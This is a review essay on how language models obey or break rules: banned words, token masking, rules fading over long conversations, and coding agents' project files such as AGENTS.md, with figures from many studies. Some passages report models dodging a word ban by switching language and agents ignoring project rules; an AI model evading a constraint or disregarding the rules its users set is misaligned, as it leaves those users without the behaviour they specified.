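Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* quotes the instruction from the published system prompt, where it appears twice verbatim. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. This is an against-prior rule, an instruction to do the opposite of what the model does by default. Project files for coding agents contain many such rules. Repeating the rule adds input text but doesn't enforce it. OpenAI doesn't report how often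 GPT-5.5 broke the rule or how often models trained after the repair mention goblins.

### Training a habit out

Unlike OpenAI's account, *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for how much models overuse particular words. The researchers compared creative writing by several open models with human texts. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in the human texts. They then trained the model to avoid lists of 2,000 to 8,000 such words and phrases.

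Each training example is a piece of text that ends just before a banned phrase, such as "Once upon a time, Princess" before "Elara". Training lowers the score of the phrase's first token relative to several alternatives that also fit, such as "Nadia" or "Freya". It stops doing this once the alternatives lead by a set margin, and it penalizes changes to the scores of all other tokens.

This removed between 83% and 92% of the banned patterns. Another language model rated the writing between 67.3 and 68.9 out of 100, compared with 67.8 before. Direct preference optimization, a common training method based on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, removed 81% to 82% of the patterns on the same lists, but the rating fell to between 54.6 and 63.0. The training damaged a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, more easily, so Paech and colleagues applied it only to the last part of that model, and it removed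 only 66% of the patterns.

Training can therefore change a model's default without the user asking, but it only changes how likely the model is to use a pattern. Gemma still produced between 8% and 17% of the patterns. Paech and colleagues did not test how well a written instruction would have worked with the same lists.

Some habits may predate the training meant to make models follow instructions. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions whose options were labelled with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and told them to reply with only the label. On a general-knowledge test, average accuracy was 63.06% with numbers, 42.16% with letters and 32.62% with Roman numerals.

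Much of the difference came from the form of the replies. On a harder test, 98.81% of replies were permitted labels when the options were numbered, but only 51.22% when they were lettered. Many models replied with a number even though the prompt asked for a letter. But Lim and Lim accepted only exact matches, so a correct reply such as "B. Kidney" would also have counted as wrong.

Lim and Lim conclude that the bias towards numbers arises in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Their evidence is thin. They compared five of the models with versions that had not gone through instruction tuning, each with and without worked examples in the prompt. Tuning narrowed the accuracy gap between the label styles in five of these ten comparisons and widened it in the other five. This supports the claim that instruction tuning doesn't reliably remove the bias,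 but tuning may have contributed to the bias where the gap widened. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the bias to instruction tuning.

### Banning the tokens instead

A mask would seem to settle all these cases, but it bans tokens, and a word is not always a token.

*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an early account by Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, uses the same example as Rana. Logit bias is a number added to a token's score before softmax. Asked for the capital of France, GPT-3 gave the token " Paris", with its leading space, a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered this to 20%, but it was still the most probable token. With a bias of −10, the model wrote "paris" in lower case, from the tokens " par" and "is". When Latitude also suppressed " par", the model answered "France is a country".

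The banned word first got through because the next most probable token was the start of another spelling of it. When that spelling was blocked too, the output complied with the ban but didn't answer the question.

OpenAI's current help page on logit bias, which only some of its models support, warns of the same problems. Even with the strongest negative bias, −100, a word can return with different capitals or as several other tokens. Suppressing a token that is only part of a word also affects other words that contain it. In the page's example, a model that can't write "pot" may recommend a "saucepan" for making soup. Whether that substitute is acceptable depends on why the developer banned "pot".

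Punctuation has many variants too, because tokens often combine it with neighbouring text. sam-paech's *squash the em-dash* (2025), a short script for one of OpenAI's chat models, has to ban 54 separate tokens to block the em dash and similar dashes, including tokens that combine a dash with "and", "which" or a closing quotation mark. The list includes the en dash, so the script also blocks its ordinary use in ranges of years. The script doesn't ban the hyphen, so the model can still interrupt a sentence with a hyphen between two spaces.

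Long lists of banned tokens do much more damage. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". Blocking the first token to prevent this word also blocks the word "cat". When they banned 8,000 patterns this way, the rating of Gemma's writing fell from 67.8 to 28, and the text contained repetition, spelling errors and incoherent passages.

The alternative from Paech and colleagues waits until a complete banned phrase has appeared, then returns to the token where the phrase began, lowers that token's probability and draws again. This removed all the banned patterns without lowering the writing score, but it was slow. The software produced 69% less text in the same time with 1,000 patterns and 96% less with 8,000, although they regard lists of this size as a stress test.

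The method also allows a weaker ban, which multiplies the first token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. At a strength of 0.2, the word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "Mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, which is too low for the software to consider, so it keeps "tapestry". The effect is similar to the exception for relevant creatures in the Codex prompt. But the software checks only probability, so it would also keep a "goblin" that was probable only because the model overuses the word.

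### A ban in the prompt and a ban on tokens compared

The board game Taboo, in which players describe a word without using a list of related ones, allows a direct comparison between instructions and decoding constraints. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and ran gpt-oss-20b with and without written reasoning before the answer. In one condition, the prompt listed the forbidden words and banned any word with the same root. In another, a mask blocked every token that matched the beginning of a forbidden word or its stem. A third method let the model complete each word and went back if the word was forbidden.

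| Descriptions that followed the rules | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Completed words checked | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

The written ban worked far better here than Rana's results might suggest. A description of up to 30 words leaves room for other wordings, whereas Rana's prompts often had only one good answer. Reasoning before the answer also helped, but in 1% of cases it used up the whole token limit, so there was no description.

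For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, the written ban even did better than the two constraints, because the constraints led the model to use the word that the other players had to guess more often. The game forbids this, but the prompt didn't mention the rule and the mask didn't cover it. With the ban in the prompt, 2.1% of this model's descriptions contained the target word, compared with 7.7% when tokens were blocked in advance and 12.4% when completed words were checked. Without reasoning, both constraints raised the figure from 3.1% to 17.5%. Once the usual related words were unavailable, the target word was evidently among the most probable words left. Masking it too would have closed this gap.

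Blocking tokens in advance also removed harmless words. One card forbids the exclamation "per la miseria", which contains the ordinary Italian words "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"). The software treated both words as forbidden and blocked 2,171 tokens, including unrelated words that begin with the same letters.

Eight people then tried to guess the words from some of the descriptions. They succeeded with 24 of the 63 written under a decoding constraint (38.10%) and 15 of the 64 written under the prompt's ban (23.44%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that the constraint pushes a model towards less obvious but more precise wording, while the instruction makes it overly cautious. However, these samples are small, and some descriptions may have been easy to guess because they contained the answer. In about 6% of the constrained descriptions, the model switched to another language, which avoids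 the banned Italian words but doesn't help an Italian player.

Rana suggests intervening in the late layers, where suppression fails. Candussio and colleagues tried something similar with Gemma. They pushed the model's internal state at layer 29 of 34 away from the directions associated with the forbidden words, instead of listing those words in the prompt. Only 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules, and 13 of the 29 that people read had switched language.

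### Obeying the ban with a worse answer

A model can also obey a written ban and write a worse answer because of it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added simple restrictions to 40 questions, such as bans on commas, bullet points or the word "the". They imposed every restriction through the prompt and never masked tokens, so their results only cover the effects of written instructions. Masking commas might have quite different effects.

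They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Another language model compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how comprehensive each was. The restrictions lowered the rating by 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. GPT-4o-mini's rating fell by 31% on average and by 42% when it had to avoid commas, which also shortened its answers from 472 words to 216. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, followed most of the restrictions at least 92% of the time, so failure to follow them doesn't explain the lower ratings.

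The size of the loss depends on the test. When the judge rated Llama's answers one at a time on informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, the restrictions lowered its scores by only 3.5%, compared with a 23.4% loss in comprehensiveness in the side-by-side test. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues take this as a sign that separate ratings miss most of the damage. But the two tests also used different criteria, and a shorter answer can be less comprehensive and still serve the reader well.

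The open models could often have written more. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer under the restriction, Llama kept 96% of the original length, Mistral 91% and Qwen 59%. When the restriction was in the original prompt, they kept only 49%, 52% and 13%. Versions of the three models without instruction tuning showed no consistent loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues infer that instruction tuning makes good answers depend on a few familiar layouts, and that banning a common token makes the model switch to a brief reply from the first words. Qwen's short answers were also partly due to inability, since some of its comma-free rewrites had four words or fewer.

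## A rule stated once in a long conversation

The bans discussed so far applied to a single answer. Users also state a rule once, such as "Answer in at most 100 words", and expect it to hold for the rest of the conversation. Twenty messages later, the rule is usually still in the model's input, but thousands of tokens may separate it from the model's next reply. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models follow such rules over 50 turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply).

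### Fifty turns

The rules come from a collection of one million real conversations with chatbots. A language model extracted them, and Canaverde and colleagues filtered the list down to 1,446. They kept a rule only if it made sense for most tasks, three judge models usually agreed on whether a reply followed it, and at least 70% of replies written without the rule in the prompt broke it. The last condition excludes requests like "Answer in proper English" and leaves rules that models seldom follow by default, such as "Don't use any pronouns".

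The model that extracted the rules also wrote the users' questions, 50 for each of 200 invented people. Every version of the test uses the same questions, and only the rules and their timing differ. In the Replace version, the user swaps the rule for a new one every five or ten turns. Accuracy is the share of replies that satisfy every rule in force. The table describes the other versions and shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last. The paper gives these drops in per cent, apparently meaning percentage points.

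| Version | Rules in force | Average fall, 11 models | Fall, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One, from the first turn | 26% | about 12% |
| Everything | Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |
| Tuples | Three, all from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| Add | One at first, then a second and a third at intervals of 5 or 10 turns | 63% | 40% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, did best overall. The other ten are open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and GLM families, with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. None of the eleven was among the strongest models available in 2026, so frontier models may decline less.

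The language model that judged the replies, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the eleven models under test. In a trial on answers written to follow or break a rule, it caught 98.8% of the violations but wrongly rejected 11.5% of the answers meant to comply. A model that always complied would therefore score only about 88% with one rule, and about 69% with three if the judge's errors were independent. These false rejections make the absolute scores too low, but they don't explain why scores fall as the conversation goes on, unless later replies are harder to judge.

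When a conversation exceeded a model's input limit, the software dropped the oldest text, which could include the rule. Dropped text can't explain the fall in the Everything version, where the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

The large fall in the Add version is partly due to the number of rules, since a reply must satisfy one at turn 1 and three at turn 50. But models also did worse in Add than in Tuples when both had three rules in force. Add became the hardest version when its third rule arrived, at turn 11 with five-turn intervals and at turn 21 with ten-turn intervals. Two of the three rules in Add are more recent than those in Tuples, so distance from the rules can't explain the difference. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones.

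### Why a new rule restores compliance

In the Replace version, accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level whenever the user stated a new rule, even at turn 41, so the models could still follow a rule late in a conversation. Canaverde and colleagues don't explain the recovery, but it probably happened because the new rule was in the latest message, directly before the reply, with no later messages to weaken its effect. The old rule, which the model may have been breaking for several turns, also no longer applied.

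Accuracy then declined again as questions and replies accumulated after the new rule, often more steeply than it had after the first turn. A model given a rule at turn 41 has 40 earlier replies in its input that it wrote under other rules, while a model given one at turn 1 has none. If models tend to imitate their earlier replies, this would explain the difference.

### Small risks over many steps

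Even a model whose compliance never declined would probably break a rule that applies throughout a long conversation eventually. If each step independently has probability p of breaking the rule, the chance of no violations in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, half of all outputs contain a violation by step 693, and about 37% have none after 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To keep 95% of outputs free of violations over 1,000 steps, p would have to be about 0.005%.

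SEQUOR's judge scored every turn separately, so its falling curves mean that the risk of a violation per turn rises during a conversation. Compounding a constant risk wouldn't lower the curves. If a model followed a rule in 95% of replies at every turn, its curve would be flat, even though only 7.7% of its 50-turn conversations would be free of violations.

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk and that one violation doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions fail in practice:

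- **Many steps carry no risk.** A rule that every reply must begin with the letter O can fail only once per reply, however many tokens the reply contains.
- **Conversations differ.** If half of them carried no risk and the other half a 0.2% risk per step, the average would still be 0.1%, but about 57% of outputs would be clean instead of 37%.
- **Violations cluster.** A model that slips into English may stay there for a whole paragraph. If violations came in runs of ten, an average rate of 0.1% would mean that a run started at only about one step in 10,000, and about 90% of outputs would be clean.
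- **The risk can rise with length.** A low rate measured in short conversations then makes long ones look safer than they are.

A mask avoids this problem for any rule it can check, because it enforces the rule as strictly at the thousandth step as at the first. Canaverde and colleagues mention one such rule, "Write your answer entirely in capital letters".

### Does the prompt's influence fade?

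One explanation for the rising risk is that the prompt has less effect as text accumulates. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If the model weighted all tokens equally, a 100-token prompt would receive half of the attention after 100 further tokens and 1% after 9,900.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal state. Xiang ran the same model on two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the internal states at each point in that text. Any difference between the states had to come from the prompts.

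Xiang proved an upper limit on this difference after t tokens, under certain conditions on the model:

difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the model. The division by t reflects the prompt's shrinking share of attention. The logarithm allows for indirect influence, because later tokens carry information from the prompt to the tokens after them, which slows the decline but can't stop it.

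Trained models give some tokens vastly more attention than others, so the limit becomes informative only after many millions of tokens, far more than an ordinary conversation contains. The evidence for fading at practical lengths comes from Xiang's measurements, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7). With an exponent of 0.6, a text ten times as long leaves about a quarter of the difference. Training speeds up the fading, since untrained versions of the models had exponents between only about 0.2 and 0.5.

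Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to offset their shrinking share of attention. In the last layer of the smallest model, this lowered the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong boost to other text lowered it only to 0.53. The shrinking share therefore causes much of the fading in this model. The full boost also made the model's predictions of ordinary text 16.1% worse, as measured by perplexity.

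These measurements don't show whether models follow instructions, because the prompts were ordinary sentences rather than rules and the models had not been instruction-tuned. A rule might also keep working even after its influence has become much weaker than it was at first.

The recovery in the Replace version of SEQUOR shows that length alone doesn't fully explain the decline. Suppose a rule has 20 tokens and each turn adds 400. If every token got equal attention, a new rule at turn 41 would start with about 0.1% of the total, and one more turn would hardly change that share. Compliance with the new rule should then start low and stay almost level, but it started high and fell. Fading can explain these results only if models give recent text extra weight, so that a rule loses influence as newer text follows it. Xiang did find that the first layer of one model came to favour recent tokens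 during training.

### Copying earlier replies

A model's own replies soon make up much of the conversation, and they strongly influence what the next reply will look like. If they follow the rule, the model tends to keep following it, even when the rule itself has little influence. After a few violations, the same tendency makes further violations more likely.

Xiang found evidence that a pattern in a model's output can sustain itself. In a small test, two models continued prompts freely, and a simple classifier used the words in a short stretch of output to predict which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, it could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, in phrasing or in genre, but it could still distinguish prompts in different languages 81% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when the same text followed both prompts, the effect of the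 prompt's language on the models' internal state faded almost as fast as the effect of a single changed word. The language evidently lasted because each new word followed text already written in it.

Copying would also explain why rules added one at a time are harder to follow in SEQUOR. When the user adds a second rule at turn 6, the model's input contains five replies written without it, most of which probably break it. In the Tuples version, the first reply has to follow all three rules, so later replies can copy a correct pattern from the start.

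*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence. The researchers built a system called REA that decides which parts of a conversation go into a model's input, and tested it with Mistral-7B on rules such as "Begin all your responses with the letter O". A program scored adherence, apparently on a scale from 0 to 10. Adherence rose from 6.63 when the system kept all of the model's earlier replies in the input to 7.89 when it removed them all.

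However, removing the replies also makes the input much shorter, which leaves a larger share of attention for the rule. Either fading or copying could therefore explain the improvement. Replacing the replies with compliant ones of the same length would separate the two explanations, but Hong and colleagues did not run that test.

### Stating a rule while breaking it

A model might also break a rule because it can no longer retrieve it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested this by splitting a conversation into two copies. The user asked the next question in one copy and asked the model to list its active instructions in the other. This shows whether a model that broke a rule could still state it, without letting the list remind the model of the rule before it answered the question.

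One study gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one lasting rule per conversation and checked whether they followed it at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. The models failed in 79 of 875 cases, but in 70 of those failures (88.6%) they could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures. The other models could still state the rule in a similar share of theirs, 27 of 32.

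Some of these 70 cases may not be violations. Zhu and Yuan counted a reply as successful only if it both followed the rule and answered the question properly. In a smaller check that scored the two separately, DeepSeek-v4-Flash followed the rule in all ten replies but answered properly in only five. The recall results are also unstable. Gemini could state the rule in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test, but in none of the ten conversations in the smaller check. Claude sometimes followed a rule and then refused to state it.

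Average success barely changed over the 12 turns of the main test, from 90.9% to 90.0%, but it fell more in longer runs. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4 fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 100% to 95.0%. In a separate test on number, format and logic rules, the six models other than Gemini followed the rule in 94.4% of cases at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50.

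Zhu and Yuan attribute many failures to pressure from the conversation. For example, a user asks for exactly three bullet points and later asks for the pros and cons of several approaches, which invites a longer answer. In another case, Claude had to write as a formal Victorian correspondent and dropped the style when the user sent an emotional message. The later questions are designed to put more pressure on the rule, so part of the decline in compliance as conversations get longer may come from their difficulty.

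A simpler cause of some failures is that models can't always count accurately while writing. At turn 50, the six models could always state the rules about numbers but followed them in only 79.2% of cases. All five failures involved counting something in the reply, such as its words.

The model's ability to state a rule also doesn't rule out fading. A request to list the instructions directs the model's attention back to them in a way that an ordinary question about headphones doesn't. The result mainly shows that the rule is still in the input and that the model can still read it.

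### Competition with retrieved text

Rules can also compete with other text within a single turn. Many business chatbots search a company's documents for each question and add the passages they find to the prompt, next to a long list of rules. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on 600 such questions. The three researchers work at Yellow.ai, which sells business chatbots.

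One of their five prompts limits an IT support agent to four sentences and 100 words, and requires an expression of empathy, a direct answer, an optional link and a follow-up question, in that order. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, counted the broken rules. The totals ranged from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or 1.1 to 2.2 per question. Following the rules and answering correctly were only loosely related. GPT-4.1-mini broke more rules than o4-mini (1,077 against 812) but answered correctly more often (86% against 78%).

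Tripathi and colleagues suggest that the rules compete with the retrieved passages for attention, but they say they could not isolate a mechanism. They did not run the same questions without the passages, a test that would have shown whether the passages caused any violations. Some of the instructions also conflict. When the IT agent can't answer, its rules prescribe one sentence about needing a specialist, while the general instructions added to every prompt prescribe a different apology.

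### Boosting attention to the instruction

If rules fail because other text draws attention away from them, giving them more attention should help. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token, in all layers. This multiplies each instruction token's weight by e^B before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If an instruction receives 2% of the attention and e^B is 10, its share rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98), or about 17%.

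| Replies that met the goal, Llama-3-8B | Instruction only | Instruction with boost |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a persona | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Express an emotion | 69.3% | 88.0% |
| Answer questions correctly | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Avoid toxic text | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Of the four goals, the boost helped most with emotion and persona, and it did not raise the share of correct answers. Too much attention to the instruction can also make the model neglect the question. When SpotLight, a rival method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention, was set high, a model told to sound sad and asked to define art wrote only about being sad. These tests used single questions, so they support the idea of competition for attention but don't show that an instruction's influence fades over a conversation.

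Xiang also tested boosting in longer outputs. A small Qwen model was told to "answer only in French" and had to write 2,048 tokens. Without boosting, 31% of its outputs were entirely in French, compared with 94% with boosting. In eight-turn conversations with a larger model, the share that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% without boosting to between 84% and 91% with it, but there were only 32 conversations per setting, so the increase could be due to chance.

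Xiang also compared an attention boost that grows with distance from the prompt with a constant boost of the same average strength. If the prompt's shrinking share of attention were the main problem, the growing boost should have worked better, but it had no clear advantage. So more attention helps, but this doesn't prove that too little attention caused the original failures. Rana's results on word bans are another reason for caution, because attention to the banned word followed the same pattern whether or not the model obeyed.

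As a side effect, when the larger model had to write to a fixed length, the boost raised the share of outputs that mentioned the instruction itself in their second half from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

### Repeating and storing the rule

Developers who can't change a model's attention can repeat the rule instead. Zhu and Yuan placed the current rule before each new message, rewrote it in a form that a program could check, and had the model retry a failed reply up to twice. At turn 12, this raised Gemini's success rate from 54.0% to 78.4% and Claude's from 88.0% to 96.0%. On average, repeating the rule accounted for 62% of the improvement, and checking with retries for 24%. This fits the recovery in SEQUOR, where a newly stated rule also worked well. But many of Gemini's replies still failed when the rule had just been repeated, so distance from the rule can't be the only cause.

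The REA system from Hong and colleagues stores lasting rules separately. A small classifier checks each user message for such rules, and the system puts the messages that contain them at the start of the input on every turn. It chooses which other parts of the conversation to include by their similarity to the current question.

| What Mistral-7B received | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.76 |
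| Full history, earlier replies compressed | 7.37 |
| Selected history, no separate memory for rules | 1.95 |
| Selected history, with separate memory for rules | 8.18 |

The drop from 8.18 to 1.95 reflects missing rules rather than fading. A rule about starting with the letter O has little in common with a question about sports, so the system often left it out of what it gave the model. When Hong and colleagues deliberately withheld all the rules from the memory, adherence was similarly low, at about 2.0. The plain model's 5.76 shows that a rule buried in the full conversation still has a considerable effect. The improvement from 5.76 to 8.18 can't be attributed to the memory alone, because it combines several changes, including a shorter input and extra training on 40,000 conversations.

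The classifier found 89% of the lasting rules, but 38% of the messages it stored were not lasting rules. These false alarms matter less than missed rules, because adding one ordinary message to the memory lowered adherence only to about 7.7, while a missed rule may never reach the model again. Coding agents avoid this classification step by reading lasting rules from a project file that a person writes.

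Storing rules creates a problem when the user changes one. REA adds rules to its memory, but Hong and colleagues describe no way of removing them. Zhu and Yuan tested what happens when software keeps repeating a rule that the user has changed or withdrawn. Models that saw only the conversation followed the old rule in 1 of 35 replies. When the software still placed the old rule before each message, they followed it in 26 of 35. When the software repeated the updated rule instead, no reply followed the old one.

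## Project rules given to coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. This software, called a harness, sends the model a task, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next action. A task can take many such steps, and a rule about how to work may apply to any of them.

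### Where an agent reads its rules

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six places where an agent finds instructions: the harness's built-in instructions, which users usually can't edit; a system prompt, which a developer can add; the description of how to use each tool; the description of how to use each skill, a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job; a file of rules that the project may contain; and the user's request.

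The file that holds a project's rules for coding agents is usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Typical rules name the package manager to use, forbid edits to generated files or require a test run before each commit (a saved set of changes). According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), at least one of the two files is present in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active repositories (shared folders that hold a project's code and history).

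Claude Code's harness loads the CLAUDE.md file at the start of every session, but Anthropic's documentation describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* adds that the harness reinserts the file's rules after compressing a long conversation, which should limit the decline in compliance seen with other rules over many turns.

### Rules that oppose a default

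Huang and colleagues tested 12 frontier models on 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages. They based their rules on a survey of real project files and added others to cover missing types. Each task came with 25 to 35 rules, spread over the five places that people can edit. Every model did every task three times, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 different rules.

An agent that obeys a rule might have behaved the same way without it. To check, Huang and colleagues ran tasks with the rule withheld on nine models, five of which were also among the 12 under test. They classed a rule as against-prior if at least five of the nine models did the opposite of what it requires. They could recover such a majority for only 287 of the 642 rules in their collection, so many other labels rest on human judgement. For verdicts on against-prior rules, the label came from the withheld-rule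 runs in 44.1% of cases, from human curation in 46.5% and from an unknown source in 9.4%.

Across all rules, compliance ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. On against-prior rules, it ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model had a lower compliance rate on these rules than across the full set, by an average of 5.81 percentage points.

That gap understates the difference between against-prior rules and the others, because the overall figure includes the against-prior rules, which supplied about half of the verdicts. The 12 models averaged about 78% on all rules and 72% on against-prior ones, so they must have averaged about 84% on the rest, a difference of about 12 points.

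Still, 72% compliance is far from ignoring the rules. Most of the probed models broke these rules when they were unstated, so stating them evidently changed what the agents did in many cases. Some of the remaining failures may also come from difficulty rather than habit. A model may skip a step by default because the step is laborious, which would make it harder to get right even for a model with no contrary habit.

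Output control rules had the lowest score of the six types, at 70.9%, compared with 82.6% for numerical limits. They also scored lowest for 11 of the 12 models. In one example, two agents wrote an extra documentation file although a rule forbade it. In another, an agent answered in the language of the files it was working on instead of the required one.

About 77% of failures were omissions, in which the agent skipped something required or did too little of it. Omissions were more common mainly because most rules require an action. Agents broke these rules only slightly more often than rules that prohibited or capped something (23.8% versus 20.8%).

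### How far to trust the judge

Many of these rules are hard to check with a program, so another language model, GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 200, and 116 cases received a usable verdict from both judges. The two agreed on only 62.1% of those cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.163 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement). Changing the judge lowered one model's pass rate in the sample by 40 points and raised two others' by 33.

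This makes both the absolute percentages and the ranking unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 85.9% might have been quite different with another judge. A model's score on a single task also varied by an average of 15.6 points over its three attempts, more than the 13.7-point gap between the best and worst models overall.

The evidence for lower compliance with against-prior rules is stronger. A judge that is too strict with every rule can't produce this gap, although one that is especially strict with unusual rules could. But the gap also appears in the 5,013 verdicts that came from code alone, such as a text-pattern search or a test script. In these, compliance with against-prior rules was on average 13.09 points below overall compliance, and it was lower for all 12 models, so the judge didn't create the gap.

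Against-prior rules scored about 16 points below the other rules in the code-only checks and 12 points below them in the full set. The gap to the overall figure differs more between the two sets because against-prior rules made up only 977 of the code-only verdicts, about a fifth, and so pulled that figure down much less than in the full set. The two sets also contain different types of rules, so it would be wrong to conclude that the judge hid more than half of the gap.

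### When two sources disagree

A project file's rules may conflict with the user's instructions. Huang and colleagues tested such conflicts in a separate pilot with nine older models. They wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules, put the two rules of each pair in different sources, and used a program to check which one the agent followed. They swapped the sources in half of the 916 runs to distinguish a preference for a rule's source from a preference for its content.

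System prompts, project files and user requests came out level, ahead of tool descriptions, with skill descriptions last. A standard model for pairwise contests, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the results into a strength for each source. The chance that source A beats source B is

1 / (1 + exp(b − a)),

where a and b are their strengths. The user's request had a strength of 0.60, tool descriptions −0.53 and skill descriptions −1.29. A user's request would therefore beat a conflicting tool description about 76% of the time and a conflicting skill description about 87% of the time. Against a system prompt, at 0.57, it would win about half the time.

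If models simply favoured recent text, the user's request should have won outright, because it comes last in the input. The tie also suggests that developers can't rely on the system prompt to override the user. However, the evidence is limited to four invented conflicts about style, and only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order.

Agents can follow a source's rules well when nothing contradicts them, even if they favor other sources in a conflict. In the main test, agents followed 78.6% of rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts. The two sources contained different rules, so this comparison doesn't show that skill descriptions work better.

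### Rules in real projects

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 public repositories. They matched each commit with the version of the project file in force at the time.

A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept those that were explicit, described a concrete action and left evidence in the changed files. The last condition excludes "Run the linter" (a program that checks code style), because a commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran it. Another model then wrote a small checking script for each remaining instruction. Of these instructions, 2,053 had an accepted script and at least one commit to which they applied.

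Mean compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either always or never. They followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in only some.

Chance alone wouldn't produce this split, even though the median instruction had only three relevant commits. If every instruction had an independent 60% chance of being followed in each commit, 28% of instructions with three commits would show an all-or-nothing result, as would 9% of those with five. The observed share among instructions with at least five commits was 86.2%.

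Faulty scripts may explain part of it. Voria and colleagues checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that only 67 did what the instruction said. The most common mistake was to treat an example from the project file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which makes a script reject nearly every commit. Other scripts were too lenient, and 62.3% of all accepted scripts reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered out commits that touched no file of the right type, but some irrelevant ones probably remained. Both errors are systematic, so collecting more commits wouldn't remove them.

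The scripts also read whole files, not just the lines the agent had changed, so an old violation could count against an agent that had only edited another part of the file.

Compliance was higher for rules about how to write the code (63.6%) than for rules about testing (49.2%), and the difference remained when Voria and colleagues left out instructions with little evidence. Copilot averaged 66.0%, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%, but the agents worked in different projects with different rules.

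### Compliance without reading the rules

The field study does not control for what agents would do without the instructions. Suppose a project file asks for test names in a certain style, and all the existing tests already use it. An agent that copies the surrounding code will comply in every commit, even if it ignores the file. This probably explains some of the 54.4% of instructions that agents always followed. To measure an instruction's effect, researchers would have to run the same tasks without it.

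Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, come close to such a comparison, with newer models. They turned the contributor guidelines of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules, each with a program to check it, and gave agents 500 bug-fixing tasks in these projects. In one condition, the prompt gave the web address of the guidelines and told the agent to look at them first. In the other, the prompt told the agent to read a local file containing the rules.

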